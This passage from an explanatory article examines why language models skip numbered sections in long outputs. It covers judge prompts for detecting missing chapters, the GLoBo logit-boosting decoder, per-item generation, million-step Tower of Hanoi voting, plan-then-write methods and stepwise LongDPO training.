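Required item: Chapter 23
Requirement: its own heading, followed by about 200 words of story

A mention of Chapter 23 in a table of contents or in another
chapter does not count.

Begin your answer with one of these words:
PRESENT  the heading is there, with story text under it
STUB     the heading is there, with little or no text under it
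MERGED   one heading covers this chapter and others
ABSENT   there is no heading for this chapter

Unless the answer is ABSENT, copy the heading and the first ten
words under it exactly. Do not grade the writing.

Document:
[the complete reply]
```

For the Lila story, a reliable judge would answer ABSENT 29 times, once for each of chapters 11 to 39. The instructions come before the document because three models in AbsenceBench did worse on number sequences when the instructions came last. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 54.2 to 42.5, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed.

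The quotation lets a program check the judge. If the heading and ten words don't appear in the reply exactly as quoted, the program should reject the answer and query the judge again. This catches cases where the judge answers PRESENT without finding chapter 23, because a forty-chapter novel would normally have one.

One ABSENT should be enough to flag the reply, for the same reason that a single critical fact was enough in the medical notes. But more questions also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the judge wrongly answers ABSENT with probability *f* each time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a complete reply of *N* items is

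$$1-(1-f)^N$$

| Wrong ABSENT answers | 40 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 39% |

These false alarms are easy to check because each one involves a specific chapter that a person can search for, whereas a low overall score doesn't show which chapter to look for.

Sending the prompt forty times means the judge reads the whole novel forty times, or about 430,000 tokens for 8,000 words of text. Asking for all forty verdicts in one reply, with a row for each chapter, uses fewer tokens. But the judge then has to write a long numbered sequence itself, and it could skip rows 11 to 39 just as the first model skipped the chapters. A program should count the rows and ask again about any that are missing, or the evaluator could request the verdicts ten at a time.

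For numbered chapters with clear headings, a program that checks the headings is cheaper to run and more reliable than a language model judge. The judge is useful when the headings vary too much for a program to recognise, or when the required items are events or topics.

Requirements of that kind need more than a yes-or-no judgment. *Beyond Omission* (2026) derives the required pieces of information from each prompt, then compares answers in Bengali and English. The count of critical omissions did not differ between the languages, but two of the three models scored worse in Bengali on coverage and success. A presence check can also miss wrong content. In the medical study, the pipeline's coverage score did worse on added or altered facts than any of the eight ordinary designs, so an evaluator should keep a separate judge for accuracy and quality.

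Both working methods in the medical study usually failed when the researchers deleted a fact's main statement but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The pipeline caught none of the 57 cases, and the single call caught four. The same problem can easily arise with events in a story. If chapter 40 has Lila remember a flood that the outline placed in chapter 23, a judge asked whether the story includes the flood could truthfully answer yes, even if chapter 23 left it out. The evaluator should instead ask the judge for the passage in which the flood happens.

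## Can skipping be prevented, and does prevention hide it?

A developer who finds chapters 11 to 39 missing can ask the model to write them, but the model has already written an ending without them, so it is better to prevent skipping. Developers can change how software picks each token, request the items one at a time, or train the model differently. The first two approaches make it harder to tell whether the model would still skip items on its own.

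### Pushing the model towards the next heading

He and colleagues built a decoding method called GLoBo, short for "Stable Generation via Logits Boosting". Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. GLoBo changes some of these scores just before the software picks a token, and it needs no extra training. For a numbered story, it works like this:

1. The software counts the tokens in the current chapter.
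2. When the count reaches a target length, the software waits for a natural pause, meaning a full stop or a line break.
3. At the pause, it raises the scores of the tokens in the next chapter's heading.
4. If no pause comes within a grace period, for example 100 tokens, it raises those scores anyway.
5. Once the heading appears, the software moves its chapter number up by one and restarts the token count.
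6. Until the last chapter begins, it blocks the token that ends the output.

It also blocks stock closing phrases such as "I hope these..." throughout. Leaving those phrases aside, let *k* be the current chapter, *N* the number of chapters requested and $s_j$ the model's score for token *j*. The new score is

$$s'_j=\begin{cases}s_j+b & \text{if } j \text{ is in heading } k+1 \text{ and the trigger is on}\\ -\infty & \text{if } j \text{ is the stop token and } k<N\\ s_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

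If the chapter has *n* tokens so far, the target is *T* and the grace period is *g*, the trigger is on when

$$(n\ge T \text{ and the last token was a pause})\quad\text{or}\quad n\ge T+g$$

A score of −∞ means a probability of zero, so the model can't stop early. The boost *b* only makes the next heading likelier. For a heading that is a single token with probability *P*, the boosted probability is

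$$P'=\frac{Pe^{b}}{1-P+Pe^{b}}$$

If *P* is 1%, a boost of 5 raises it to 60% and a boost of 10 raises it to 99.6%. These values are illustrative, because He and colleagues describe the boost only as "a strong positive bias".

### Do the rules block a jump?

As published, these methods don't prevent skipping. Nothing in them lowers the score of a later heading, so the model can still write "Chapter 40" after chapter 10.

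The boost might not have been on when the Lila story skipped. The story's chapters were about 75 tokens long. If the target was 200 words, or about 267 tokens, chapter 10 would still have been too short to turn the boost on when the model wrote "Chapter 40".

The description is also unclear about headings of several tokens. The software moves to the next chapter once "a title token" appears. If any token in the heading counts, the boost could end after the word "Chapter", which every heading shares, and the model would then generate the number without the boost. The code may well treat the whole heading as one unit.

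Blocking the stop token could limit the damage after the model skips ahead. If the software only counts headings, it would treat "Chapter 40" as the eleventh chapter, keep the output going and later push the model to write chapter 12. If it reads the number 40, it would let the model stop, leaving the skipped chapters unwritten.

A stricter rule would fix this. At the start of a line, the software could set the score of every heading except the next one to −∞. The model could still mention chapter 40 in the middle of a sentence, but it couldn't start that chapter early.

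### What GLoBo achieved

The table gives the average number of sections Qwen2.5-7B wrote in the story task with and without GLoBo.

| Sections requested | Without GLoBo | With GLoBo | Words with GLoBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1,504 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 2,478 |
| 50 | 43.33 | 45.00 | 8,056 |
| 100 | 10.33 | 88.00 | 15,651 |
| 200 | 8.33 | 147.20 | 31,582 |
| 500 | 3.00 | 327.20 | 59,534 |

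The table leaves out the 20-section task because GLoBo's section count and standard deviation on that task are identical to LongWriter-8B's, which looks like a copying error.

In a separate test with greedy decoding, the model averaged 88.0 of 100 sections (15,651 words) with GLoBo and 10.3 (445 words) without it. Both sets of figures are oddly identical to those from the main test, but the improvement is far too large for a small error in the averages to explain. The best of four other decoding methods on the same model averaged 28 sections.

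The 12 missing sections are puzzling because the model couldn't have stopped early if the software really blocked the stop token until the last section. It might have hit a token limit or skipped some headings, but He and colleagues don't say which.

GLoBo reduced the model's speed from 20.4 to 18.2 tokens per second, a loss of 10.8%. The longer output adds much more to the total time than the slower speed does. At those speeds, 445 words take about half a minute and 15,651 words take about 19 minutes.

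The paper's abstract reports that GLoBo increases the base model's average length by 148% and reduces volatility by 69%. Both figures come from comparisons with a different model, LongWriter-8B. The average length with GLoBo was 15,651 words, which is 148% more than LongWriter-8B's 6,320 and about 35 times the base model's 445. The length variation coefficient with GLoBo was 14.0%, which is 69% lower than LongWriter-8B's 45.4% but only about 18% lower than the base model's 17.0%.

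### Requesting one item per call

A simpler way to prevent jumps is to have a program, not the model, number the chapters. The program keeps the list of required chapters, prompts the model for chapter 1, saves the reply under a heading the program supplies, and then prompts for chapter 2.

| | GLoBo | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| Where the counter is | In the decoding software | In the program that sends the requests |
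| How the next number is chosen | The model chooses, usually after a boost | The program chooses |
| Can the model jump ahead? | Yes, under the published rules | Only by adding extra headings inside a reply |
| Access required | The model's scores at every token | An ordinary API |
| How the model sees earlier chapters | They are already in its output | The program sends them again, or sends a summary |

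The last row affects the amount of input. If every request includes all the earlier chapters, forty chapters of 200 words need a total of about 208,000 tokens of earlier text as input for under 11,000 tokens of output. For 500 chapters, the input grows to about 33 million tokens. Sending a summary instead makes the input much shorter, but the model may then contradict a detail that the summary left out.

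### A million moves without an error

In the most extreme test of this approach, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). At ten tokens per move, the list alone would take about 10.5 million tokens, far beyond the output limit of any model mentioned so far.

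Each call covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, a short strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call. So the model didn't have to find a strategy, remember earlier moves or decide when to stop.

One wrong move could still ruin the solution, so the program requested each move several times. It accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. Replies counted as the same answer only if both the move and the position matched.

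Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, and that in the worst case all the wrong replies agree with one another. If errors are independent, the chance that a lead of *v* votes picks the right answer for all *s* moves is

$$P(\text{no errors})=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{v}\right)^{-s}$$

For the 20-disc puzzle, this gives:

| Wrong replies | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
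|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 34% | 99% |

Voting works badly when the model tends to make the same mistake each time. To reduce this, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Their format check included a small test for missing items, which required the position to contain each of the 20 discs exactly once. About a tenth of replies over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. Discarding these replies reduced the number of moves for which the first two votes were both wrong.

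The system got every move right. Most moves took three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. In the two wrong replies the paper prints for that move, the model treated disc 14 as the top disc on a peg where disc 2 was on top.

With at least three votes per move, the run needed more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round of voting was 256 tokens. If replies in the other rounds were at least that long, the system generated over 800 million tokens, about 77 times as many as the list of moves alone. Meyerson and colleagues say that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

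Asking for several moves per call would reduce the number of calls, but two replies would have to match on every move in the group. For a 1% error rate per move and a 95% chance of overall success, the paper's cost formula implies that groups of ten cost about 9% more than single moves, and groups of 1,000 cost about 17,000 times as much. The formula leaves out the saving from sending the instructions less often, so small groups might be cheaper in practice.

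Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own summary of the research, presents the result as evidence that reliability depends on how a task is structured. That is a reasonable conclusion about carrying out a known procedure, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about finding one, because the prompt supplied the procedure.

The voting also relies on each move having one right answer. A program writing a novel could use the same loop, but it would need another way to catch mistakes, because three good versions of chapter 11 would never match word for word.

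### Writing from a plan

Someone has to choose a report's sections, whereas a puzzle's rules determine its moves. In plan-then-write generation, a model first lists the sections with a length for each, then writes them one at a time. AgentWrite, which Bai and colleagues used to make long training examples, works this way.

In *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AgentWrite with a single call by having models summarise each of 100 sets of three scientific papers in 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 words. They also tested their own version, RAL-Writer, which repeats relevant passages from the papers at the end of the prompt for each section. The table shows length scores, where 100 means the summary reached the requested length and 0 means it was no more than a third of that length.

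| Model | Method | 4,000 words | 8,000 words | 16,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Single call | 19.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AgentWrite | 100.0 | 93.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | RAL-Writer | 100.0 | 87.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Single call | 14.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AgentWrite | 97.2 | 74.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RAL-Writer | 99.8 | 91.2 | 40.2 |

Planning made a very large difference at 4,000 and 8,000 words. At 16,000, the summaries were often much too short, partly because some plans allotted too few words to their sections. The writing program can't correct the shortfall if it follows the plan.

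The same thing could happen with numbered items. If a model's plan for a novel lists chapters 1 to 10 and chapter 40, the program will request only those eleven. It should therefore compare the plan with the required chapter numbers before any writing begins.

Writing sections separately can also cause repetition. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, note that models tend to treat each section as independent and repeat content across sections. Their benchmark scores redundancy separately.

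### Training on one step at a time

Training can change what the model does in an ordinary single call. LongDPO, the stepwise method that raised length scores more than feedback on whole replies did, trains a model on pairs of possible continuations. Ping and colleagues collected the pairs with a tree search. In outline:

1. The model writes four versions of the next part of a text, each up to 2,048 tokens long.
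2. A larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, scores each version from 1 to 5 on seven principles.
3. The software picks the version with the highest average score that doesn't contradict facts saved from earlier parts. It pairs this version with another one chosen at random.
4. If the preferred version scored 2.5 or less on average, the model rewrites it using suggestions from the larger model.
5. The search continues to a depth of up to four parts.

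The training then makes the preferred version likelier and the other one less likely. If *q* is the request, *h* the text so far, *w* the preferred continuation and *l* the other one, the loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(w\mid q,h)}{\pi_{0}(w\mid q,h)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(l\mid q,h)}{\pi_{0}(l\mid q,h)}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Ordinary DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses the same formula with whole replies and no *h*.

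The completion rates on LongGenBench give a different picture from the length scores:

| Model and task | Before training | Whole-reply DPO | LongDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama version, short | 46.0% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama version, long | 34.5% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen version, short | 98.9% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen version, long | 58.7% | 82.2% | 85.0% |

Whole-reply training accounts for most of the gain in completion, and working step by step adds another 1.7 to 4.4 percentage points. So finer feedback may help a model reach a requested length without much changing how many items it writes.

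The written suggestions also contributed to the length scores. For requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words, the Llama version scored 81.1 with whole-reply training, 83.9 with stepwise training alone, and 87.8 with stepwise training and suggestions. The last figure is an average over several thresholds for rewriting.

LongDPO doesn't directly reward a complete sequence. A part of 2,048 tokens has room for about seven chapters of 200 words, so the model could skip chapters within a single part. Whether the training discourages this depends on whether the larger model gives a lower score to a part with a gap.

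### What a complete set of headings still shows

Suppose a model would normally end its story after chapter 10, but GLoBo keeps pushing it to start the next chapter until it reaches chapter 40. All the headings may then be present, and the chapters may be the right length, because GLoBo waits for the target length before pushing for the next heading. But the model could have filled chapters 11 to 39 with slightly altered copies of chapter 10.

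When each item is generated in a separate call, counting headings is even less useful for detecting skipped items, because the program writes the headings itself. If the model answers the request for chapter 23 with only "Lila rested", the count still includes chapter 23.

The content therefore needs its own test, which checks for stubs and copied text and whether particular chapters meet their requirements. The last chapter needs the same checks under GLoBo, because the model can stop as soon as that chapter begins.

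He and colleagues provide some reassuring evidence about content. With GLoBo, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 68.7% to 2.7%, and the LLM judge's average score on the 100-section story stayed at 86.7%. Three people who didn't know which model had written each text also rated a sample of 100 outputs, giving an average score for following instructions of 8.4 out of 10 with GLoBo and 5.2 without it.

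These are averages over whole texts, so they could hide a weak stretch in the middle. The human ratings may also measure completeness poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.5 for following instructions, although it wrote only about four of the 100 sections in the story task. The paper doesn't specify which tasks the rated texts came from, so the raters may have seen texts with fewer omissions.

A good score for the whole system can also hide a model's mistakes. The Tower of Hanoi system made no errors in over a million moves, but about one in 1,000 of the model's shorter replies was wrong. The program therefore had to outvote or discard roughly 1,000 wrong answers in each full round of voting. Users of the whole system can rely on its overall result, but anyone planning to use GPT-4.1 mini without the voting needs to know the error rate for single replies.

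GLoBo's 88 sections likewise show what Qwen2.5-7B can produce with help, and the base model's 10 sections are a better guide to an ordinary call. LongDPO avoids this problem because it trains the model itself, so researchers can test the trained model in a single call with no extra software.

Developers can recover some of the hidden information by keeping a log. GLoBo's software could record each time the stop token had the highest score before it was blocked, or a later chapter number scored higher than the next one in sequence. The first such event is the most informative, because once the software intervenes, the model is continuing text it wouldn't have written by itself, and later events don't show what it would have done alone.

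When items are generated one at a time, a log can't show whether the model still skips, because the model never selects the next number. To find out, a researcher has to request the whole sequence in one call with the prevention turned off, and report that result alongside the system's score.
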